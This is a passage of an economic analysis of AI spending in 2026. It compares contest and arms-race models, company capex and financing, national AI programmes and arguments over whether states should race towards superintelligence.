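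In Gan's model, companies that race put 50% of their computing into capability research and finish the modelled period in 18 months. If a lottery awards the same prize instead, the share drops to 0.33% and the period lasts 55 months. Under a common rule that maximises the companies' combined value, the share is 0.06% and the period lasts 69 months.

Gan assumed the 50% and set the strength of the contest so that the model would produce it, so the gap between 50% and 0.33% is not a measurement of the race effect. The laboratories in the lottery hold back only because delay gives safety research time to reduce the danger. If safety research achieved nothing, Gan notes, neither racing laboratories nor those under a common rule would slow down. The model shows that a contest can overcome a company's caution, but not how much it does so in practice.

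It also holds total computing growth fixed, so the race changes only how a laboratory divides its budget. The research part could still grow severalfold without the laboratory raising more money.

In Gan's main case, each laboratory's research share rises with the number of laboratories, from 11% with two to 50% with three and the 95% limit with four. This differs from Tullock's result partly because Gan divides a given total danger among the laboratories, so each takes less account of the danger it creates as their number rises. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the contest gives it the strongest incentive to do research when there are three competitors, and a weaker one when there are more.

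In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies choose when to stop developing a technology instead of how much to spend on it. Both advance at the same speed, and neither can restart once it has stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a company would if it wrongly believed its rival was about to stop.

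The race can add at most the difference between those two points, which is sometimes zero. If a rival's progress doesn't change the percentage by which further progress would raise a company's own profit, the two companies stop where a monopolist would. The race raises spending when a stronger rival makes further progress more valuable, for example because customers leave whichever company falls behind.

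### Rivalry or demand

Executives have often argued that spending too little on AI is riskier than spending too much. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in being too slow.

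Pichai's reasoning is weaker evidence for a race than it first appears, because he added that Alphabet could put surplus data centres to other uses, which would make overbuilding tolerable even for a company without rivals. Zuckerberg worried about being out of position when a decisive technology arrived, which is closer to what the contest models describe. Both men also had to justify large budgets to shareholders, so they had reason to make these statements whatever their real motives.

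In Tullock's model, a company doesn't raise its spending in response to an increase by an equal rival, so when one company raises its spending plan and another follows, that is not clear evidence of a race. Suppose two companies each spend 0.5% of GDP in pursuit of a prize worth 2%. If one doubles its budget to 1%, the other does best to cut its own to 0.41%, because each extra dollar now adds less to its chance of winning. With three or more equal rivals, even a small increase by the others is a reason to cut back. In Gan's main case, a laboratory doesn't react to a small slowdown by one of its rivals.

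Companies that raise their budgets together must therefore be responding to something that the simple contest leaves out. One company may see another's plan and conclude that the prize is bigger than it had thought. The companies may have running costs like those in Lee and Wilde's model. They may also be reacting separately to the same customers. The largest technology companies report their results within days of one another, so the dates of their announcements seldom help to tell these explanations apart.

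There is substantial evidence of demand for AI infrastructure. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue from Google's cloud business was 103% higher than a year earlier, while Microsoft's Azure grew by 48% and Oracle's cloud business by 62%, according to Asianet Newsable. All three had grown more slowly the quarter before. The bank UBS took this growth, along with advance orders for computing capacity, as a sign that demand would last. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) treats expected demand as the key factor in how much AI companies invest.

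Demand and rivalry are hard to separate even in principle, because a company that can't serve its customers loses them to competitors. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* describes how companies could face losses and financial stress if they build too much, or lose ground to competitors, including Chinese ones, if their service disappoints. Losing customers this way is ordinary competition, which becomes a race in the forecasting models' sense only if a temporary lead brings a lasting prize.

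How a company divides its computing between customers and research is more informative than the total. Anthropic devoted a growing share of its computing to research while it was turning customers away, which current demand doesn't explain. The company must have expected the research to be worth more later.

A company that came to believe human-level AI was close would spend more on it even without a rival. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) observed that five technology companies had R&D budgets of more than $10 billion a year, while no AI laboratory had annual funding of even a few billion. They inferred that nobody had made a convincing case that human-level AI was close, because otherwise these companies would have been investing far more. On this account, spending rose after 2020 because investors came to believe that success was within reach.

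Better evidence would come from events that affect rivals and customers differently. UBS listed several signs that could mark a turning point in AI investment, including slower revenue growth at AI laboratories, idle cloud capacity, and price cuts that fail to attract enough new use. If these signs appeared and research budgets kept growing, current demand could no longer be the main reason for the growth. Another test would come if a lawsuit or a failed funding round forced a laboratory out of the market. The remaining companies would need more capacity to serve its customers. If they also slowed their research after the rival left, the race had been driving part of that research.

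It is not known how much the race between companies raises spending. Rivalry probably adds to research spending, given what executives have said and how laboratories use their chips, but the 2026 figures don't show that it accounts for most of the increase.

### Copying, sharing and cash

A company that expects others to copy its model cheaply within months has little reason to spend money on being first. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) explains that in patent races with weak legal protection, the leader's discoveries spread through imitation, reverse engineering and staff who change jobs, which makes the follower's research more effective. In an extreme version of Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule.

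In practice, copying takes time, and a laboratory can keep its most valuable methods secret. Gan points out that delaying publication gives the publisher a head start for as long as the delay lasts, so companies still have some reason to race. Copying is therefore a reason to expect a smaller prize and smaller budgets, but it would end the race only if it were nearly immediate or if the early months of a lead were worth very little.

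The prize might also be shared among several successful companies, which by itself doesn't weaken the incentive to spend. Dickson et al. (2018), in *Rent seeking incentives in share contests*, note that a company's share of total spending in Tullock's formula can be either its chance of winning the whole prize or the portion of the prize it receives for certain. The two are equivalent for a company that cares only about expected profit, so the budgets in the table apply to both. Spending falls, however, when companies receive part of the prize regardless of what they spend. If two companies split half of the 2% prize equally and competed for the rest, each would spend 0.25% of GDP instead of 0.5%.

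Competition can also shrink the prize by forcing prices down. In *Power Couple?* (2026), two AI developers choose how capable to make their systems and then set prices. Competition between them can reduce what each earns from additional capability, while a dominant developer with concentrated profits has a stronger incentive to expand its computing. Under Tullock's formula, going from two rivals to three raises the industry's total spending by a third if the prize stays the same, so the total falls if the third company's arrival cuts the prize by more than a quarter. That could plausibly happen if customers saw the companies' models as interchangeable.

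Companies can also run short of cash. According to GlobalData figures published by IT-Online, Alphabet's capex was $132 billion, while its cash from operations was $127.1 billion. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capex, was -$61.8 billion. Oracle raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion from shareholders in its 2026 financial year. A company's own cash therefore no longer limits its spending, but the amount lenders and shareholders are willing to provide eventually will.

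If companies are already spending all they can raise, more rivalry can't increase their budgets much. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) models this situation. In the model, returns rise so steeply with the quality of an AI system that companies invest as much as their finances allow, and for most of them the investment doesn't pay off. More rivalry could still raise spending if it made investors willing to provide more. But a company at its limit spends the same amount whether it is racing a rival or serving a booming market, which makes it even harder to tell whether rivalry or demand explains the spending.

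### Proposals to slow down

In 2026 the heads of several laboratories argued publicly for slowing AI development, and their statements also help show how much they respond to rivals. At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If both men meant what they said, they were running their companies faster than they would have liked because of their rivals. But they were talking about the pace of development, and neither said that his company would spend less.

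Amodei returned to the subject in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Neither commitment limited spending or computing.

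In late September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to safety controls and audits, but as Gan notes, the accord carries no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, such an agreement doesn't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up. Requiring every laboratory in the model to devote 25% of its computing to safety instead of 5% lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, but the laboratories respond by raising capability research from 50% of their computing to 75%.

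Evaluators inside laboratories could still help a later agreement by making it easier to see whether a rival had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that when companies learn of a rival's stop too slowly, both may race forever, because neither can count on the other to respond in time. But when companies only partly trust each other, faster detection can delay the first stop, because each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

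Spending plans showed no sign of slowing in the weeks after the accord. Alphabet kept its 2026 capex plan unchanged, and Meta raised the lower end of its own. In November, UBS raised its forecasts for total AI capex to $1 trillion in 2026 and $1.4 trillion in 2027, citing stronger commitments from the largest data-centre operators. These plans are an imperfect test of the pacing proposals, since a laboratory could slow its research and use the same chips to serve customers. A cut in the project's budget would show up first in the share of computing that goes to research, but the companies don't regularly publish that share.

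## How rivalry between states raises spending

A government can fund an AI project for years through taxes and borrowing, without sales or an expected profit, so rivalry could push a public budget higher than a company's lenders would allow. No government has announced an AI project on the scale of MTAIR's 1% of GDP, but military budgets provide more than a century of evidence on how states respond to a rival's spending.

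### Richardson's arms-race model

In Tullock's model, a company has no reason to match an increase by an equal rival. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, assumed that states do match each other. He began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains that Richardson left open what his variables measured, and that later researchers often chose military spending as a share of GDP. If *x* and *y* are the shares that two countries spend, the model is

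d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two shares change. Each country's share rises in response to the other's, with a strength of *k* for the first country and *l* for the second. Each also falls in proportion to its own level, at the rates *a* and *b*, because high spending strains the economy and reduces public support. Richardson called the constants *g* and *h* "grievances", meaning hostility or ambition that would make a country arm even if its rival had no weapons.

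The shares stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero. Solving the two equations together gives

*x* = (*kh* + *bg*)/(*ab* − *kl*)

*y* = (*lg* + *ah*)/(*ab* − *kl*)

Spending settles at these levels only if *ab* is greater than *kl*, which means the two countries' restraint outweighs their reactions to each other. If *kl* is greater, the formula gives negative shares, and actual spending grows faster and faster.

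The table shows two identical countries with *a* = *b* = 1 and *g* = *h* = 0.5% of GDP. Time is in years, and both start from zero.

| Reaction to the rival (*k* and *l*) | Steady share of GDP | Share after three years | Time to cover half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.48% | 0.7 years |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.78% | 1.4 years |
| 0.8 | 2.5% | 1.13% | 3.5 years |
| 0.9 | 5% | 1.30% | 6.9 years |
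| 1 | None | 1.50% | – |

Two countries that ignored each other would each spend 0.5% of GDP, so any spending above that is the effect of the race. The effect is small when each country reacts weakly to the other's spending, and very large when the reactions are almost strong enough to cancel the restraint. At a reaction of 1, each country's spending rises by half a percentage point of GDP every year, without limit.

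Even good data on the first years of a race would be little help in predicting where spending would stop. After three years, countries whose spending will level off at 5% of GDP have reached 1.3%, while countries whose spending never levels off have reached 1.5%.

Adding rivals makes each project smaller in Tullock's model, but here it can raise spending. If two identical countries each react to the other with a strength of 0.6, each ends up spending 1.25% of GDP. If a third identical country joins and each reacts to both of the others with that strength, each country's total reaction is 1.2 and spending never settles.

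A country's fear of its rival presumably depends more on how much the rival spends than on what share of GDP that represents. China's GDP is roughly $20 trillion at market exchange rates, compared with $32 trillion for the United States. The United States would therefore need 0.63% of its GDP to match each extra 1% that China spent, while China would need 1.6% of its GDP to match each extra 1% of America's. These two ratios multiply to 1, so the difference in size doesn't affect whether the race settles, but the smaller economy has to spend a larger share of its GDP to keep up.

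Richardson's equations have no budget limit. Economists usually add one by including national income. The equations also describe habits rather than plans, and Smith quotes Richardson's remark that they show "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

### Where military burdens settled

Britain before 1914 followed a rule much like a Richardson equation. As Smith notes, its policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. When Germany began building battleships in earnest, Britain built more. By common estimates, German naval spending roughly doubled as a share of national output between 1900 and 1913, to just under 1%, while British naval spending was about 2%. Total military spending in 1913 was about 3% of output in Britain and 4% in Germany.

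The naval race between Britain and Germany had eased before the First World War. From 1912 Germany gave priority to its army, which faced France and Russia, and the navy's leaders accepted that they couldn't catch up with Britain. But total military spending was still rising when the war began.

The share of GDP that the United States spent on its military varied widely during the Cold War, even though the rivalry lasted for decades. It rose from about 5% in 1950 to about 14% in 1953, during the Korean War. It was around 9% for much of the next fifteen years, fell below 5% by the late 1970s, climbed to about 6% under Ronald Reagan and dropped to 3% by the end of the 1990s. The closest it came to a steady level was 9%, which lasted only while the United States was rearming after Korea or fighting in Vietnam.

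The share of output that the Soviet Union spent on defence is much less certain. The official defence budget left out most of the spending, and Soviet prices didn't reflect costs. Until the mid-1970s the US Central Intelligence Agency put the share at 6–8%. In 1976 it raised the estimate to 11–13%, mainly because it concluded that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than it had thought. Its assessment of Soviet forces hardly changed. Its estimates for the 1980s were around 15–17%, and some outside economists thought the true figure was above 20%.

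The estimated share of GDP that a country spends on its military can double even if the country builds no more weapons. The Soviet economy was also much smaller than the American one, so an equal military effort would have taken a larger share of it. Both problems would affect any comparison between American and Chinese spending on AI.

The decline in the American share in the 1970s also fits the model badly. Soviet spending wasn't falling, so the reaction terms should have kept the American share up. The end of the Vietnam War and domestic budget pressure explain the decline better. The cuts of the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed, are closer to what Richardson's equations predict.

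NATO members have tried to agree on a share of GDP to spend on defence. In 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, they pledged to move towards 2% within ten years. Only three members met the target at the time, and the average for Canada and the European members was about 1.4%. That average reached about 2% in 2024, with much of the increase coming after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2025 the allies set a new target of 5% by 2035, with 3.5% for core military needs and 1.5% for related spending such as infrastructure and cyber defence.

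The NATO targets were meant to stop allies from relying on each other's armies, so they don't show how much states would spend in an unregulated race. For eight years, most members that missed the target faced few consequences. The allies also replaced the target once the threat grew. Governments can meet part of the new target by relabelling infrastructure spending they had already planned.

In both the Korean and Ukrainian cases, the largest increases followed an invasion. Governments were responding to an event that changed their view of a rival, rather than matching the rival's budget year by year. These military burdens also cover whole armed forces. A single AI project at 1% of US GDP would cost about a third as much as the entire US military.

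### What statistical tests found

Richardson tested his model on the two alliances that fought the First World War. Their military spending grew exponentially between 1908 and 1914, which he took as support for the model. But Smith points out that spending could grow in the same way without a race between them, because of pressure from arms manufacturers and officials inside each country, or because both sides were responding to a third party.

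Later researchers tested directly for a reaction by checking whether one country's spending helped to predict the other's. *Arms Race Modeling* applied such a test to twelve pairs of countries that scholars commonly describe as arms race rivals. In most pairs, the two countries' spending turned out to be independent. Much of the quantitative research on the United States and the Soviet Union has also failed to find the expected reaction, and repeated studies of Greece and Turkey haven't produced clear evidence of one.

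The rivalry between India and Pakistan gave Richardson's model better support. Smith reports evidence of a stable reaction between their military budgets, measured in constant dollars, from 1962 to 1997. The relationship seems to have broken down around the time both countries tested nuclear weapons. In *Arms Races*, Miller, Pitcher and colleagues found some interaction in data from seven races, but a curved, asymmetric relationship fitted the data better than Richardson's straight lines. In their preferred model, the follower's arms grow exponentially with the leader's, while the leader responds to the follower along a different curve. If that model is right, forecasters could not take a single value of the coefficient *k* from one race and apply it to another.

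Smith concludes that the evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type is limited. The results depend heavily on how researchers measure spending, how many years they include and which other influences they allow for. A failed test may mean that the countries weren't reacting to each other, or only that the researcher chose the wrong measure. Researchers can also keep changing the specification until they find the reaction they expected. However, last year's military spending is a very good predictor of this year's.

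Rivalry may still affect spending in ways the tests don't measure. Governments may respond to what they expect a rival to do, which past budgets don't capture, or to its weapons rather than how much it spends. But the evidence counts against calculating an AI budget from how strongly states have reacted to rivals' military spending in the past.

### Public and private money for AI

The best-known proposal for a state AI project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to be first to reach artificial general intelligence, which it defined as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. According to The Washington Times (2024), the commission also wanted the government to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre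 companies.

MeriTalk reports that the proposal was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations and included a "DX rating" for AI programmes. This is the Pentagon's highest priority rating. Suppliers must fill orders that carry it before any others, so it could give a project more chips without increasing its budget. The commission named no sum, and Tong notes in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission stressed partnerships with companies but gave no specific investment strategy.

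Congress didn't create the programme. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), the commission's next annual report called for a large initiative in quantum technology as well as AI. Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, but little interest in regulating AI companies. Support for winning a race is thus compatible with a small public budget, since a government can also try to help its companies by not regulating them.

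American programmes since then have mostly followed that approach. In January 2025 President Trump stood at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan for OpenAI, SoftBank and other private investors to put $500 billion into data centres over four years. In July the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In November Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to apply AI to scientific research, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The department's first round of investments in the programme, in December, totalled about $320 million.

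In China, public money makes up a much larger part of the total. Bank of America forecast in 2025 that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach 600–700 billion yuan that year, with up to 400 billion coming from the government. Alibaba, one of the largest private investors, had pledged 380 billion yuan over three years. China's GDP in 2025 was about 140 trillion yuan.

| Spending | Source of money | Amount | Share of the country's own GDP |
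|---|---|---|---|
| First Genesis Mission investments | Public | $320 million | 0.001% |
| Defense Department contracts with four laboratories, combined ceiling | Public | $800 million | 0.0025% |
| OpenAI's compute, 2026 (May forecast) | Private | $50 billion | 0.16% |
| Capex of the four largest American buyers, 2026 | Private | $720–740 billion | 2.3% |
| Chinese AI capital spending, 2025 forecast | Public and private | 600–700 billion yuan | 0.4–0.5% |
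| The government's part of that forecast | Public | up to 400 billion yuan | 0.3% |
| Alibaba's pledge, yearly average | Private | 127 billion yuan | 0.09% |

The American public programmes in the table would have to grow several hundredfold to reach 1% of GDP. The table omits some US government spending on AI, such as the roughly $3 billion a year that civilian agencies have been spending on AI research. But that is only about 0.01% of GDP, and it is spread across many separate projects.

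China's 0.3% is closer to MTAIR's figure, but it isn't a single project's budget either. Local governments, state funds and state-owned companies spread the money over data centres, chip production and many competing developers. Public and private spending are also harder to separate in China, where state funds invest in private companies and state-owned telecoms operators build data centres for commercial use.

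These figures make it unlikely that Chinese spending is driving America's. Even if the United States matched China's share point for point, with *a* and *k* both equal to 1 in Richardson's model, China's 0.5% of GDP would account for only half a percentage point of American spending. The largest American companies alone spend 2.3% of GDP, which customer demand and domestic competition can explain.

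Chinese developers' achievements might still influence American budgets. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at a much lower cost, and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. A government that reacts to a rival's models may spend more when the rival becomes more efficient, even if the rival's spending falls. Equations that contain only the two countries' budgets would not include this effect.

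Whether China is racing towards very advanced AI is in dispute. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China doesn't yet appear to be racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American actors constructed almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence. Much of the lobbying for policies meant to beat China comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from them. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

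The absence of public signs is only weak evidence against a secret programme, and whether China is racing makes a large difference to spending. If the United States reacted to China with a strength of 0.9 and China didn't react at all, the table's other values imply that the United States would settle at 0.95% of GDP and China at 0.5%. If China reacted equally strongly, both would reach 5%. Rendall and colleagues warn that China could start to race if it came to believe the American story of a race.

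### Arguments over whether states should race

The case for a state project usually starts with the claim that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in *Situational Awareness*. He added that a comfortable lead would make the technology safer, because the United States could use part of the lead for safety research and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

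*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts that superintelligence would give a state a military advantage, and argues that this makes racing to build it self-defeating. If superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat the world's armies would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could use it against their own country's democracy.

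Secrecy might prevent an attack, but a project of this size would be hard to hide. A rival might also hold back because it thought it could win the race itself. Katzke and Futerman point out that the race would then be so close that Aschenbrenner's lead wouldn't exist, and neither would the time for safety work it was supposed to provide.

The choice between racing and restraint can be described as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too. In one example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these values, a state can expect to do better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

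That low threshold depends on racing alone being worth only 2. If it were worth 9, a state would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If it were worth more than 10, each state would race whatever the other did, which is the prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore largely about how valuable a lone victory would be, after allowing for war and loss of control.

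Katzke and Futerman give an example in which even a cautious state would race. Suppose the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control, building the system is the less dangerous choice. An agreement would have to bring the second risk below the first, which is why they strongly emphasize verification.

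Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, but they doubt that states would keep a promise to stop. Armed forces want some of the capabilities, such as hacking, that a pause would forbid, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect sabotage, or the threat of it, to restrain states instead. A state that saw a rival racing for dominance could corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

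Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building data centres deep underground to protect them from sabotage would take three to five times as long as usual and raise total costs to several hundred billion dollars. A project could therefore spend more than 1% of US GDP, or $320 billion, and get much less computation than the same money would buy above ground. The prospect of sabotage might also persuade a government not to start such a project. Public spending on AI could still rise if states competed in other ways that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, including making more AI chips at home.

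Rendall and colleagues question how well the threat would work, because cyberattacks might not stop a large programme and it is hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They think the risk of an attack would be greater if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also mention political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, states have less to gain from winning, and so less reason to race or to sabotage each other.

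In reply to Aschenbrenner, Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear how an American lead would become an international safety regime. China might attack first or refuse to submit, and an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. They add that a lead improves safety only if the government holding it cares about safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that countries could favour a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest.

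Compliance with all these proposals remains difficult to verify. Katzke and Futerman believe inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, partly because its energy use and supply chains would be visible. This was more plausible when only a dedicated project needed enormous data centres. In 2026 companies use such centres to serve customers and can switch the same chips to research, so an inspector would have to know what the chips were computing as well as where they were.

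The United States and China took a small step towards talks in September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two sides scheduled another exchange to take place by November.

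Talks between governments about incidents could make each less quick to assume the worst about the other's projects, even though they don't limit budgets. In Richardson's model, that matters more than a general improvement in relations. For two countries heading towards 5% of GDP, reducing the grievance terms by a fifth lowers the steady share to 4%, while reducing the strength of their reactions to each other's spending from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers it to 2.5%.

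## What a fixed share could mean, and what would hold spending there

In both Cotra's model and MTAIR's, the AI budget eventually grows only as fast as GDP. Theories of rivalry support this only under certain conditions. In a Tullock contest, spending stays at a constant share of GDP if the value of the prize does too. In Richardson's equations, spending settles only if the rivals' restraint outweighs their reactions to each other's spending. Forecasters also use "fixed share" in four senses, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

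### Four meanings

A ceiling share is the largest fraction of GDP that a project's budget could reach. Cotra's limit of 1% on the cost of a training run is an example. A ceiling can be correct even if spending always stays far below it.

A steady share means that spending settles at a fixed fraction of GDP and then grows at the same rate as GDP. In MTAIR's model, the budget of racing companies rises to the R&D share of large technology firms and stays there.

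A peak share is the highest share of GDP that spending reached in any one year. American investment in telecoms and fibre networks peaked at 1.2% of GDP in 2000 and then collapsed, according to *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (2026) by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo.

A share set by policy is one that a government or an alliance chooses and tries to keep to, such as NATO's former target of 2% of GDP for defence. It lasts only as long as the government or the alliance's members want to keep it.

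A peak in spending shows that the ceiling was at least that high, but it doesn't show that spending could have stayed there. American housing investment, for example, fell from 6.6% of GDP in 2005 to 3.0% by the end of 2008. The ceiling may also be well above the peak, because spending can fall when the work is finished as well as when the money runs out.

Mistaking a peak share of GDP for a steady one can double the estimate of a project's total spending. A project that spent 1% of GDP every year for ten years would spend 10% of a year's GDP in total. A project whose spending rose evenly to 1% over five years and then fell evenly to zero over the next five would spend half as much.

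### If GDP doubled

Suppose GDP doubled overnight and nothing else about AI changed. If a share of GDP is the right way to describe a project's budget, the budget should double too.

If GDP doubled, the project's budget would also double if the value of the prize determined the budget and the prize was a fraction of the economy's income. The same would happen if a government gave the project a fixed share of its tax revenue, or if the project was already taking all the money that savers would lend, since tax revenue and savings both grow with GDP.

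If GDP doubled, a project whose task had a fixed cost would need the same budget as before, and so only half the share of GDP. This would be the case if HLMI took a certain amount of computation and the price of computation stayed the same. Better hardware would then reduce the share further every year. Salaries are a partial exception, because they would probably rise if GDP had doubled through higher productivity.

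An AI project probably falls between these cases, as the earlier example of a lone company shows. In that example, the prize is worth 2% of GDP, and the company's best budget is 0.5% of GDP, which gives it an even chance of success. If GDP and the prize double but the task gets no harder, the best budget rises by 83% in dollars but falls to 0.46% of GDP. After four doublings it is 0.22% of GDP, because success is already likely and extra spending adds little to the odds.

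For the share to stay constant, the task would have to become more expensive as the economy grew. That could happen if companies always moved on to a more ambitious model when they had more money. This assumption is less natural for HLMI, which is a fixed target by definition. A spending ceiling tied to GDP is easier to defend, because a society can afford to spend more as its income grows, even if the project doesn't need more money.

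### Cash and debt

Until 2026, the largest technology companies paid for most of their data centres with cash from their operations. That year, several of them began to spend more than their operations brought in. Amazon's operations produced $168.3 billion in the year to September 2026, 29% more than a year earlier, but its free cash flow was -$42.4 billion, according to its third-quarter results (Amazon, 2026). GlobalData gives a figure of -$61.8 billion, which appears to cover only the first nine months of 2026.

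Alphabet had negative free cash flow in the second quarter for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, as CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports. The outflow grew from $5.9 billion that quarter to $9.1 billion in the third, although $5.2 billion of the $9.1 billion was a one-off European fine. Meta (2026) reported an outflow of $2.1 billion.

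Alphabet, Amazon and Meta generate about $470 billion a year in cash from operations, or 1.5% of US GDP, based on third-quarter rates for Alphabet and Meta and a full-year rate for Amazon. They plan capex of about $560 billion in 2026, or 1.75% of GDP. If they could use neither outside money nor savings, they would have to cut planned capex by about a quarter of a percentage point of GDP.

The largest companies have had little trouble filling the gap. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares during the third quarter, more than four times its cash outflow, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. It held $265.1 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover outflows at that rate for about seven years. Amazon's quarterly interest costs more than tripled in a year to $1.7 billion, as Exame's *Amazon tem margem recorde e AWS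 acelera, mas lucro decepciona* (2026) reports, but that was 6% of its operating profit. Meta approved a new class of non-voting shares, partly to make raising capital easier, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Jumps 3% After-Hours After Q3 Revenue Beats Expectations*.

Smaller companies find it harder to raise money. The "neoclouds", which borrow to build data centres and rent out the computing, had to offer lenders better terms after investors sold off their debt. UBS estimates that neoclouds account for about 8% of AI capital spending, compared with 80% for the five largest spenders, Asianet Newsable reports. The bank therefore thinks delayed projects and mergers among the weaker companies are more likely than a general collapse.

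Oracle has depended heavily on outside money. It expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, when it hopes to pay for its own growth, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

Companies could borrow to keep spending at a fixed share of GDP for a long time, but their interest costs would rise. Suppose they borrow an extra 0.3% of GDP every year at 6% interest, and GDP grows by 4.5% a year before adjusting for inflation. After ten years, interest on the accumulated debt would equal about half of that year's new borrowing. After about thirty years, it would equal all of it.

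Even a company that spent only its own cash wouldn't necessarily spend a constant share of GDP. Amazon's cash from operations has been growing several times as fast as the economy. Spending limited by cash flow would become a steady share of GDP only when the companies' profits stopped growing faster than GDP.

### Share prices

Investors can restrain spending by selling a company's shares, which makes raising money more expensive and puts pressure on managers. After the third-quarter results, Alphabet's shares fell 12% in a day, their largest percentage fall ever, according to bdnews24's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). Amazon's shares fell 4.3% on the day it reported and as much as 7% more in the hours after its results. Microsoft's shares rose more than 5%, and its free cash flow was positive and better than analysts expected.

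Other news could explain much of these share price movements, even though they look like reactions to capex. Alphabet and Amazon both missed forecasts for advertising revenue, and technology shares fell generally on the day of Alphabet's record loss. Meta's shares rose after its results, even though its free cash flow was negative and it had just raised the lower end of its capex plan.

The falls didn't lead to cuts either. Alphabet had said its capital spending would rise significantly in 2027, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that Amazon would spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026. Microsoft did lower its plan for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion, but it attributed its low third-quarter spending to late delivery of outside computing capacity and said it had not changed its overall plans.

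One investor told CNA that a 2027 capex figure of $300 billion from Alphabet could scare the market. That would be about 0.9% of US GDP, although much of it would serve Google's cloud customers. If investors refused to support more than that, they would impose a ceiling close to Cotra's 1%, but it would apply to the company's entire capex, and an AI project would get only part of that.

### The revenue a share of GDP needs

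Investors eventually want data centres to earn back their cost. The revenue needed depends on how long the equipment lasts and what return investors require. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), Jessica and Jonathan Wachter assume that AI equipment lasts four years and that investors require a return of 15% a year after inflation.

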